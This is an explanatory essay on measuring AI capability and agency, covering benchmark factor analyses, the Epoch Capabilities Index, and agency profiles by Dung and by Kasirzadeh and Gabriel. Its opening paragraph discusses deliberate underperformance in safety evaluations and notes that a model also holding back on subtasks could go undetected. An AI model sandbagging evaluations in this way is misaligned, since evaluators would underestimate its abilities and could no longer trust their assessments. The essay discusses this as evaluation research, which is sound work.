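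The formula's most practical use may be to check other tests. If a model makes poor use of its skills during a safety evaluation, the evaluators will underestimate what it could do if it tried harder. *GDM paper* suggests that unexpectedly low goal-directedness could also be a sign that a model is deliberately underperforming. But a model that also held back on the subtasks could go undetected, because its estimated capability would fall too.

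## How many dimensions lie behind benchmark scores

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, which gives some reason to rank them on a single scale. Several researchers have used statistical methods to estimate how many separate abilities lie behind benchmark scores. Their studies are about capability, so they bear on agency only through the capabilities that agents need. Some of the benchmarks consist of agentic tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or repairing software from a command line, but success at these tasks doesn't show how far a system acts without approval or how fully it pursues a goal.

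### Correlations, components and factors

Suppose researchers test many models on four benchmarks, two of knowledge and two of agentic tasks. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculate a correlation, which is 1 if the models' scores rise together along a straight line and 0 if they show no tendency to rise together.

| | Science quiz | History quiz | Web tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
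| Science quiz | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| History quiz | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Web tasks | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coding tasks | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Researchers first rescale each benchmark's scores to a variance of 1, so the total variance for these four is 4. The first component here weights all four benchmarks equally and accounts for 3 of the 4 units, or 75%. The second, which must be uncorrelated with the first, is the knowledge scores minus the agentic scores, and it accounts for 0.6 units, or 15%.

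Because the first component gives every benchmark a positive weight, each later component must give some benchmarks positive weights and others negative weights. A contrast like "good at agentic tasks, bad at knowledge" will therefore appear even if being good at one never makes a model worse at the other. The informative results are which benchmarks fall on each side and how large the contrast is.

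Factor analysis treats each score as the result partly of hidden variables, called factors, that affect several benchmarks, and partly of influences specific to that benchmark, including luck. Two accounts fit the table exactly. In the first, there is a knowledge ability and an agentic ability, each correlating 0.89 with its own two benchmarks and 0.75 with the other ability. In the second, one general ability affects all four benchmarks, and two smaller, unrelated abilities each affect one pair. Testing more models on these benchmarks wouldn't show which account is right, because both predict the same correlations.

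Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many components to keep. They generate random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks to see how large the components become by chance. They keep a component only if it exceeds the component of the same rank in 95% of the random sets. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that, for 22 models and four benchmarks, the first component had to exceed 1.81 units and the second 1.30.

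In the example, the first component passes easily, but the second cannot pass because the first leaves only one unit for all the others. A larger sample wouldn't help, because as random samples grow, each of their components approaches 1 unit, which is still more than the second component's 0.6. Parallel analysis would therefore keep one component even if two distinct abilities had produced the scores.

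### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks. It found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. If scores followed a bell curve, two models picked at random would swap places between benchmarks about 25% of the time across categories and about 20% of the time within a category. So the subject of a benchmark makes some difference to the rankings, but not a large one. Some of the correlations are based on as few as five models tested on both benchmarks. Correlations also tend to be higher for benchmarks that include both old and new models, because a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test.

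This agreement is Epoch's reason for giving each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula behind it is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope together with every model's capability, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, the expected score rises to 73% when capability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks, but two models can be compared even if they have no benchmarks in common. The published units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on it.

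In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis objects that the equal steps come from the formula. Going from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95% only because Epoch assumed a logistic curve. If the curve were a straight line, the first gain would be more than three times the second. In a comparison that Lewis cites from the index's own paper, the logistic curve and a straight line with flat ends fit the data almost equally well, each explaining between 86% and 87% of the variation in scores. If researchers stop assuming that all benchmarks share one shape of curve, they can use the scores only to rank models, not to measure the gaps between them.

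Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference overall, because the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. A more serious problem is that the benchmarks keep changing. If progress slowed but each new benchmark was more sensitive to small differences in ability, scores could rise as they would under steady progress. The index can distinguish the two cases only by relying on the assumed curve. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. Lewis thinks this might explain why the index appears to speed up in 2024, but admits that a real acceleration would also fit the data. The index is good evidence of which models are ahead, but much weaker evidence of how far ahead they are.

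Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of benchmark scores. The first component explained about half the variance, so a score based on it alone leaves out the other half. The second component was borderline by parallel analysis. It had positive weights on agentic tasks, such as office work in a simulated company and operating a computer, and negative weights on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

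This component is the closest thing in Epoch's data to a separate agentic dimension, but it would be a poor measure of agentic ability because it shows how much better a model does on agentic tasks than expected from its general level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks highest on it and GPT-5 lowest, although GPT-5 is 20 points ahead on the index and would probably do better at most agentic tasks. A regulator who sorted models by this component could inspect the weaker agent first.

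### Paid work, release dates and prediction

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure anything that general test scores miss. The data came from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on all the models. Zhu kept 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks are economic. In GDPval, judges compare samples of professional work. Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of command-line tasks, and in two benchmarks from the τ-Bench family, an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results are based on those.

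The first component accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance (79.4%), compared with 1.79 expected from random data. The second accounted for 0.91 units, below the threshold of 1.57, so Zhu retained one factor.

Part of this pattern comes from newer models doing better at nearly everything. Among children aged four to twelve, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age, but the tallest eight-year-old doesn't necessarily know the most words. Zhu adjusted for release date by fitting a line that predicts each benchmark score from it, then analysed only the differences between actual and predicted scores. If scores on a benchmark rise by 20 points a year, a model released six months after another should score 10 points higher. If it leads by 12 points, its adjusted lead is 2.

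To see how far the first factor dominates, Zhu extracted three factors and compared their shares of the variance that the benchmarks have in common. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after the adjustment. The 14.9-point drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu acknowledges that the adjustment also removes some real connections. For example, if a new training method improves both coding and science, the adjustment removes the resulting correlation even though it is more than a coincidence of timing.

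After the adjustment, parallel analysis still kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks failed the test Zhu had set in advance for a separate factor. No rule supported the three-factor version, but in it all four economic benchmarks had their largest weights on the same factor, which Zhu describes as "agentic and work-realistic". That label seems generous, because a broad knowledge quiz that penalises made-up answers had a weight of 0.69 on this factor, while the two customer-service benchmarks had only 0.54 and 0.50.

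Zhu also hid the scores on each economic benchmark in turn and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks, using either a model's average score or its scores on three factors. With ridge regression, a linear method that predicts from a weighted sum, the factors explained 80.8% of the variation in the hidden scores, compared with 77.1% for the average. The factors' mean squared error was lower by 0.037 in standardised units, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055. A second linear method gave nearly the same gain.

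Decision-tree methods, which sort the models through a series of yes-or-no questions, gave the opposite result. Using three factors instead of the average raised the error by 0.23 for one tree method and 0.18 for the other. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted better overall, and the tree methods probably had too few cases to use the extra inputs. That is reasonable, but the original plan did not specify which method would take priority.

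Even the linear result is only modest evidence for several abilities. The average weights all 11 benchmarks equally, while a regression on the factors can fit the weights to the data, so a single ability measured with better weights might also have beaten the average. The factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the gain isn't specific to economic or agentic work. Hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a harder test, which Zhu did not run.

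Given the release-date results, ranking models that came out a year apart mostly shows which is newer, so a buyer choosing between current products learns more by comparing models from the same few months.

### Different data, different counts

Kearns used a much larger sample, 4,395 models tested on 19 short reasoning tasks, and parallel analysis kept five factors instead of one. Scores on these tasks were also less correlated, averaging 0.64, compared with 0.79 for Zhu's benchmarks. After Kearns adjusted for model size, the average fell to 0.48.

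In the standard factor model, the dominant factor, which tracked model size, accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and assumes a logistic curve, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that adding size showed that the dominant factor was illusory. But a version with the logistic curve and no size variable gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so most of the change seems to come from the curve. The choice of curve can therefore change the apparent number of large factors as well as the distances between AI models.

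Krakauer analysed 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, or 77% after a release-date adjustment like Zhu's. Krakauer also compared two groups of seven models, and the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among those released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the next six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers taking different technical paths. That may be right, but the groups are very small, and some of the benchmarks were becoming too easy. When all the models score near the maximum, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so correlations fall even if no developer has specialised.

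Krakauer's evidence that models trade one ability for another is weaker. After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing that component would produce this pattern by itself. Because the component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, so a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. With five benchmarks of similar variance, the correlations would average about −0.25 whatever the models were like. Of the other three correlations, one was close to zero. The other two are more informative because they were clearly positive, linking hard mathematics with hard science and simple arithmetic with writing short programs.

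Adding people to the data makes a single dimension much harder to defend. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and doctoral-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern. An extension of Epoch's index therefore scores every test-taker, human or AI, on four abilities, one of which covers agentic tasks, and weights them differently for each benchmark. But most test-takers have tried only a few of the benchmarks, so many different sets of abilities fit the scores equally well. Repeated runs gave consistent sets only after the modellers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything.

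A single test can also measure different abilities in people and in models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They then gave newer models and 11 people a game of searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the wrong ones. For people, the game was mainly a test of remembering where they had looked, and they scored 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their moves. Several models scored close to zero on the hardest picture version even with the full record, so a high score from a model reflects something other than good memory.

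### Dimensions chosen in advance

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoided these disputes about counting by choosing their dimensions before they looked at any results. They drew on research in psychology, animal cognition and AI to write scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand a question can make, each with levels from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five concern fields of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need for it. They treat human time, the basis of METR's time horizon, as something that makes a task harder without requiring any particular ability.

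The researchers used GPT-4o to apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To find a model's ability on one dimension, they select the questions on which no other demand is higher, and estimate the level of demand at which the model would succeed half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. A profile made up of these scores doesn't depend on which other models were in the study. In a factor analysis, a new group of models can change the factors, and Zhou and colleagues point out that two analyses published a few months apart found different ones.

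A profile can also predict failures that an average would miss. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 facing a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability, 2.25, is well above the average demand, 1.25, but the model should fail because its second ability is only 2 and the question demands 4.

Choosing dimensions in advance doesn't prove that they are separate in AI models. Some of the demands nearly always occur together in existing benchmarks, so few questions test one without the other. But among the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, larger models did better mainly on knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better on reasoning and, more surprisingly, on understanding people's minds. If different kinds of engineering raise different abilities, that is better evidence for separate dimensions than a small second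 component. None of the 18 dimensions measures agency, and the questions are all text, so the method would need new scales before it could produce a profile of an agent.

### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it raises performance on every task. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch treats its second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

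Psychologists have argued since 1904 about how many dimensions lie behind people's test scores. That year, Charles Spearman proposed that a general intelligence, *g*, explains why scores on different mental tests correlate. Godfrey Thomson replied that the correlations would also arise if each test drew on a sample of many small abilities and the samples overlapped. Krakauer therefore distinguishes the well-established use of *g* as a statistical summary from the unestablished claim that *g* is a cause.

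A dominant factor in AI benchmark scores likewise shows that certain abilities rise together in the models tested. It doesn't settle whether they are one ability, as the knowledge and agentic benchmarks in the first example show. Training a model further on agentic tasks alone could help settle this. If its scores in unrelated subjects rose by as much as the general factor predicts, that would support the deep account. If only its agentic scores rose, the abilities would be separable, even though they had always moved together.

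The pattern may not hold for systems built differently from language models. Lewis suggests that a common axis works for language models because they resemble one another, just as one works for people because human brains are similar. AlphaGo planned at a superhuman level in the board game Go but could do nothing else. Language models' benchmark scores therefore give little reason to expect a warehouse controller that plans well to also answer questions well, or to place it on the same scale as language models.

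## Agency profiles: Dung's account and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

A profile lets us describe a self-driving car, a Go program and a chatbot without assuming that they belong on one scale. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes a profile of agency that covers animals and people as well as AI systems.

### Dung's five dimensions

The most basic of Dung's dimensions is goal-directedness. A system has it in a minimal form if it seeks out certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance, so that attributing goals to it helps people predict its behaviour. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances, and so does a chess program. A pocket calculator doesn't, because attributing the goal of giving correct answers to it doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

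Higher goal-directedness requires a system to represent the likely outcomes of its actions and the value of each outcome, and to choose accordingly. A system that has only learned which actions tend to be rewarded acts from habit. Psychologists use outcome devaluation experiments to distinguish goal-directed from habitual action in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness. A rat that acts from habit keeps pressing, while one that represents the outcome presses less.

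Dung describes autonomy as the ability to function without deliberate outside intervention. Animals start acting on their own, but ChatGPT acts only when prompted. A highly autonomous system also relies more on learning than on innate or pre-programmed knowledge, as cats do when they acquire new preferences.

Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without anyone else's mediation. A system that only gives information to a person, who then acts on it, has no efficacy. One that acts while a person supervises and corrects it has low efficacy, and one that acts on the physical world with no help or monitoring has high efficacy. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, therefore have less agency in this one respect.

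Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Dung counts a system as planning only if it has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because they lead to others. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. In Dung's view, a system has this ability if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, and if it has beliefs that it can revise in light of evidence and combine with different goals. By definition, none of the five dimensions requires consciousness.

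Dung favors a profile over a yes-or-no answer mainly because a profile is more informative. A theory that counts only people as agents can't describe how a chatbot differs from a chess program, nor can one that counts nearly every animal and AI system. Different questions also call for different dimensions. Whether a system matters morally may depend on intentionality, because a being that reflects on its interests and endorses them arguably cares about them. Whether it could seize power depends more on autonomy, efficacy and planning. Dung treats both connections as controversial, but we couldn't state either one if agency were only a yes-or-no matter.

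Informativeness is a weaker argument against treating agency as a scalar. Separate measurements of a person's legs, trunk and head carry more information than total height, yet height is still a scalar. To show that agency isn't a scalar, Dung would need pairs of systems in which each scores higher than the other on some dimension. Dung argues that a system could score high on any of the last four dimensions and low on the rest, but this claim is about what the concepts allow, not about existing systems.

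On Dung's account, "A has higher agency than B" can be shorthand for a comparison on one dimension. Taken literally, it is true if A dominates B. Dung doesn't assume that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency.

Dung's account also contains a category. A system without minimal goal-directedness scores zero on the other four dimensions and is not an agent. A robot that moves at random can move and knock things over without help, but Dung still gives it no autonomy or efficacy because its behaviour serves no purpose.

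### Levels from 0 to 5

Dung gives examples of high and low values but doesn't score a set of systems on every dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) do so in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science, the earliest from 1995, and drew out four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each dimension has levels from 0 to 5, and the autonomy levels adapt a scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. The table paraphrases the levels for three of the dimensions.

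| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the person in charge dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task automatically | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stands ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
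| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | A complex goal split into subgoals | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Can also generate its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

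Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and affect it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel work out its level from a second table, which combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems: AlphaGo, which plays Go; ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model with tools such as a browser; and Waymo's self-driving cars. The two language models are now old, so the ratings are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a guide to current products.

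| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In three of the six pairs, one system dominates the other. Claude dominates both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car dominates AlphaGo. In the other three pairs, neither system dominates. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores lower on the other three dimensions. The car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on three dimensions and higher than Claude on two, but both language models are more general.

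Comparing the four systems on autonomy and generality alone would give the same results for all six pairs, so efficacy and goal complexity make no difference to the comparison. Without generality, though, the car would dominate every other system in the table.

Generality is also the dimension with the weakest case for being part of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that some of the seven definitions don't explicitly mention it. Dung's list doesn't include it, and Shavit and colleagues tried to keep it separate from agenticness. Someone who thinks generality isn't part of agency can therefore say the car is more agentic than Claude, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile doesn't rank the two.

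Adding a dimension to a profile can make two comparable systems incomparable, but it can't reverse which one dominates. A longer list is therefore safer, but it lets us rank fewer pairs of systems. Researchers have not settled on a list. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) tries to define agency independently of intelligence, and proposes preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence as a starting point. Lassiter and Bent include learning, and consistency across memory, context and intent. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions, which shows that other researchers find them useful but not that they are the right ones.

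*Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that a theory of agency should be quantitative but doesn't need to give a single number, because whether a doctor has more agency than a lawyer depends on whether the problem is medical or legal. A doctor and a lawyer could have identical profiles on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, and even a long list of traits may not capture this difference. To do so, a profile would need a separate value for each trait in each field of work.

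### How the efficacy table combines two factors

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort agents by their causal impact. An observation-only agent can't change its environment. A constrained agent has small and usually temporary effects, an intermediate one makes substantial and lasting changes, and a comprehensive one has nearly full control.

They also sort environments into three types. In a simulated environment, such as a game, people can often undo what the agent has done. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people, as a chatbot does when someone follows its advice. In a physical environment, the agent acts on objects directly, and the results may be irreversible.

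| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the three active rows, each level is the row number plus the column number minus one, with those rows numbered 1 to 3 from the top and the columns 1 to 3 from the left. An intermediate agent in a physical environment is in row 2 and column 3, so its level is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, which is the Waymo car's rating.

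No additive rule can reproduce the whole table, whatever numbers we choose for the rows and columns. A constrained agent ranks higher in a physical environment than in a simulated one, so "physical" must have a larger number than "simulated". An observation-only agent would then also have a larger total in a physical environment, but the table gives it a 0 in both.

Multiplying the row and column values solves this problem. Suppose the four rows have the values 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the columns have 1, 2 and 4. The products in the active rows are then 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, in the same order as levels 1 to 5 and with ties in the same places. The products in the top row are all 0, which fits the idea behind the table because an agent that can't act has no effect in any environment. Similarly, in Dung's account, a zero on minimal goal-directedness makes the other four dimensions zero.

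If we ignore the top row, addition and multiplication fit the order equally well. Tversky (1967), in *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement*, points out that logarithms turn a multiplicative model into an additive one if all the values are positive. Zero has no logarithm, so we can distinguish the two rules only by the observation-only row.

### What evidence could support the table

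Tversky was extending conjoint measurement, a way to measure several factors at once when researchers can observe only the order of their combined effects. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published the theory's first full version in 1964. Researchers try to assign a number to each level of each factor so that adding or multiplying the numbers reproduces the observed order. If such numbers exist, researchers can use the trade-offs between factors to work out how large the differences are between the levels of each factor.

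In the efficacy table, a constrained agent in a mediated environment ties with an intermediate agent in a simulated one. If efficacy is a sum, then moving from a simulated to a mediated environment adds as much as moving from constrained to intermediate impact. A constrained agent in a physical environment also ties with an intermediate agent in a mediated one, so moving from a mediated to a physical environment adds the same amount. The two environmental steps must therefore be equal, though nobody has measured either directly.

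With enough observed trade-offs of this kind, an additive rule would give an interval scale. But a multiplicative rule would turn equal differences into equal ratios. Level 5 could therefore represent five times as much efficacy as level 1 or sixteen times, and we can't tell from the order of the systems which is right.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose the ties in their table instead of observing them. They describe the levels as heuristics and say that the relative weights of the environments may need adjusting. To test this, researchers could describe agents of the nine active kinds to experts who had never seen the table, and ask them to compare each of the 36 pairs. Better still, they could compare the damage the agents' mistakes cause.

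The first check would be whether experts rank the environments in the same order at every level of impact. If they ranked physical environments above mediated ones for constrained agents but below them for comprehensive agents, neither adding nor multiplying positive numbers could reproduce their rankings.

A stricter test involves three rows and three columns. Suppose experts judge that

- a constrained agent in a mediated environment has at least as much efficacy as an intermediate agent in a simulated one, and
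- an intermediate agent in a physical environment has at least as much as a comprehensive agent in a mediated one.

If efficacy is a sum, we can add the two inequalities and cancel the terms for intermediate impact and the mediated environment, which appear on both sides. The result is that a constrained agent in a physical environment has at least as much efficacy as a comprehensive agent in a simulated one. If experts accepted both inequalities but denied this result, no additive rule would fit their judgements. The requirement that the third inequality hold whenever the first two do is called double cancellation. The table satisfies it only because its levels come from a sum.

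Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that other factors, such as the speed of an agent's actions or whether people can reverse them, could improve the table. Researchers would then have to vary all the factors together. Tversky illustrates why with two psychological theories of performance. Clark Hull's theory multiplies learning, drive and incentive, while Kenneth Spence's multiplies learning by the sum of drive and incentive. If an experimenter holds any one of the three constant, both theories make the same predictions about order.

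A more basic problem is that many current agents don't fit any of the three environments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a financial AI that executes trades worth millions of dollars by itself. Its environment isn't simulated, because the money is real, or mediated, because no person stands between the AI and the market, or physical, because the AI doesn't touch any objects. An agent that deletes a company's database doesn't fit either. Claude's efficacy rating of 3 partly reflects its ability to act directly through software, but the table has no column for such actions.

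### Whether other raters would agree

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a reason for every rating but don't report whether other raters would choose the same levels. They give AlphaGo a 3 for autonomy because it plays without oversight but people start and end the games and deal with technical problems. It could also get a 1, since playing Go is a single automated task, or a 4, since it makes every move alone once a game has begun. They rate its efficacy 1 because it can affect only the outcome of a game, but they also say it has completely mastered that small domain, which sounds closer to level 3, comprehensive impact in a simulated environment.

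Small disagreements about the ratings could remove all the incomparable pairs. If AlphaGo were rated 2 for autonomy and the Waymo car 3 for generality, the four systems could be ranked from AlphaGo at the bottom, through ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude, to the car at the top, with each dominating all those below it. The change to AlphaGo's rating is quite plausible, but the change to the car's is hard to defend because driving and navigation are closely related tasks. The contrast between the car and the language models is therefore better evidence that agency is a profile than the contrast between AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5.

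Staufer and colleagues did more to check their index of 30 agents. At least one other annotator reviewed each of the 1,350 entries, and the reviewers found discrepancies in 37 (2.7%). This low rate is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well people would agree on levels of autonomy, because many entries are simple facts such as prices and release dates, and reviewing someone else's answer is easier than reaching the same answer independently.

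The wording of the levels also makes some dimensions overlap. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale runs from doing one task alone to doing all tasks alone, and their generality scale from mastering one task to mastering all of them. A system that learned many new tasks might rise on both scales, even if people supervised each task as closely as before. Raters could avoid this by judging autonomy only within the tasks a system was built for, but the levels don't include this restriction.

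Dung's dimensions of autonomy and efficacy are hard to separate for a different reason. Suppose a delivery robot works alone, and then its owner hires someone to monitor it and correct its mistakes. On Dung's definition, the robot's efficacy falls from high to low, even if it still delivers the same parcels. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, its autonomy falls and its efficacy stays the same. A system's efficacy can therefore change on one profile but not on another, even though both use the same term.

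Objective measures could help, but they may not agree with one another either. To measure causal impact, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment, which is how far an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. They propose cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but give no evidence that agents on either side of a cut-off differ in an important way.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention three measures of goal complexity: the time a person would need for the task, as in METR's time horizon, the length of the shortest description of the goal, and the computing resources needed to achieve it. A programmer can describe winning at Go in a few lines, so the goal is simple by the second measure, but it can be very complex by the third because the game has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that selecting and validating measures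 remains a significant task. Lassiter and Bent find a similar gap in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose nine benchmarks test specific skills, such as competitive programming, rather than the components of their own five dimensions.

### One model, several profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that one model's profile may vary greatly with its tools and environment. Without its tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could affect the world only by writing to people, so its efficacy would probably fall to ChatGPT-3.5's level. They also expect better reasoning to raise autonomy and goal complexity, and memory to raise goal complexity. Researchers could test these predictions, and find out how separate the dimensions are, by adding one component at a time and having raters score the model on each dimension without knowing which component was added.

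Even a single product can have several values on one dimension. Staufer and colleagues rated autonomy on a different scale, from 1 to 5, and found that a chat product might be at level 1 in ordinary conversation and between 3 and 5 during long research tasks. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, is at levels 1 to 3 while someone designs an agent, but the finished agent can run at level 5 when a database change triggers it. Giving such a product one number for autonomy would mean picking one of these values or averaging them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing each deployment regularly, but leave open how much an agent can change before it counts as a different agent.

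Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw each profile as a four-sided shape on a chart with four axes. Readers can easily see which dimensions are high, but they may also take a larger shape to mean a more agentic system. The shape's area is half the product of two sums, one for each pair of opposite values, so it depends on which dimensions are opposite each other on the chart.

Suppose one system scores 5 for autonomy and goal complexity and 1 for efficacy and generality, while another scores 3 for everything except generality, where it scores 2. On a radar chart with autonomy opposite goal complexity, the first system's shape has an area of ½ × 10 × 2 = 10 and the second's has an area of ½ × 6 × 5 = 15. If autonomy is opposite efficacy instead, the first area rises to ½ × 6 × 6 = 18 and the second stays at 15, so the order reverses even though the scores are the same. Among the four systems that Kasirzadeh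 and Gabriel rated, rearranging the axes never reverses the order, but it can increase AlphaGo's area by a fifth. A table or bar chart avoids this problem.

### Separate dimensions and separate safeguards

Critics can object that a profile leaves regulators with the hardest decisions. If the Waymo car and Claude are incomparable, their profiles don't determine which needs stricter rules, and regulators still have to decide.

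Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's proposals suggest a reply: regulators often don't need an overall ranking because each dimension calls for its own safeguards. Occasional reviews may be enough for an agent at autonomy level 1, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. High efficacy in physical environments calls for impact assessments and comprehensive safety measures. Generality affects whether one industry's rules are enough or regulators need rules that apply across several. Goal complexity affects how testers evaluate a system. They can check a program that summarises documents by comparing its summaries with human-written ones, but they may need to examine the internal reasoning of an agent that balances many long-term goals.

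This approach doesn't require anyone to decide whether the car or Claude is more agentic. The car would get continuous monitoring and strict physical safety requirements, and Claude would get rules that cover the many kinds of work it can do. Both would need advanced methods for checking how they pursue their goals.

Regulators can write these rules as cut-offs, which need only ordinal levels and no weights. A rule for systems at level 3 or above on both autonomy and generality would cover only Claude, and a rule for systems at level 4 or above on efficacy would cover only the car.

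Some safeguards depend on more than one dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy is undesirable unless developers have wholly contained the system's efficacy, limited its capabilities and robustly aligned it with what people want. A regulator who set autonomy rules without considering efficacy would treat a game-playing program and a power-station controller alike. A profile contains the information needed to avoid this mistake, but someone still has to write the rule that combines the dimensions.

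The reply also works less well when a team has time to audit only one of the two systems, because the team would need a reason outside the profile to choose between them, such as how many people each could harm.

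## Levels of autonomy set by the user's role and observed in use

Autonomy has the longest history of numbered levels of any dimension in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people control underwater vehicles remotely, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation, from level 1, where a person does everything, to level 10, where the machine does the whole task without help. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, traces the levels that engineers now use for self-driving cars back to this scale.

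### What the driving levels put in order

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels for dividing the work of driving between a person and a system. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver monitors the road. At Level 3 the system also monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over when it signals. At Level 4 it can bring the car to safety by itself after a failure, though it works only in the conditions its designers chose. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled person could.

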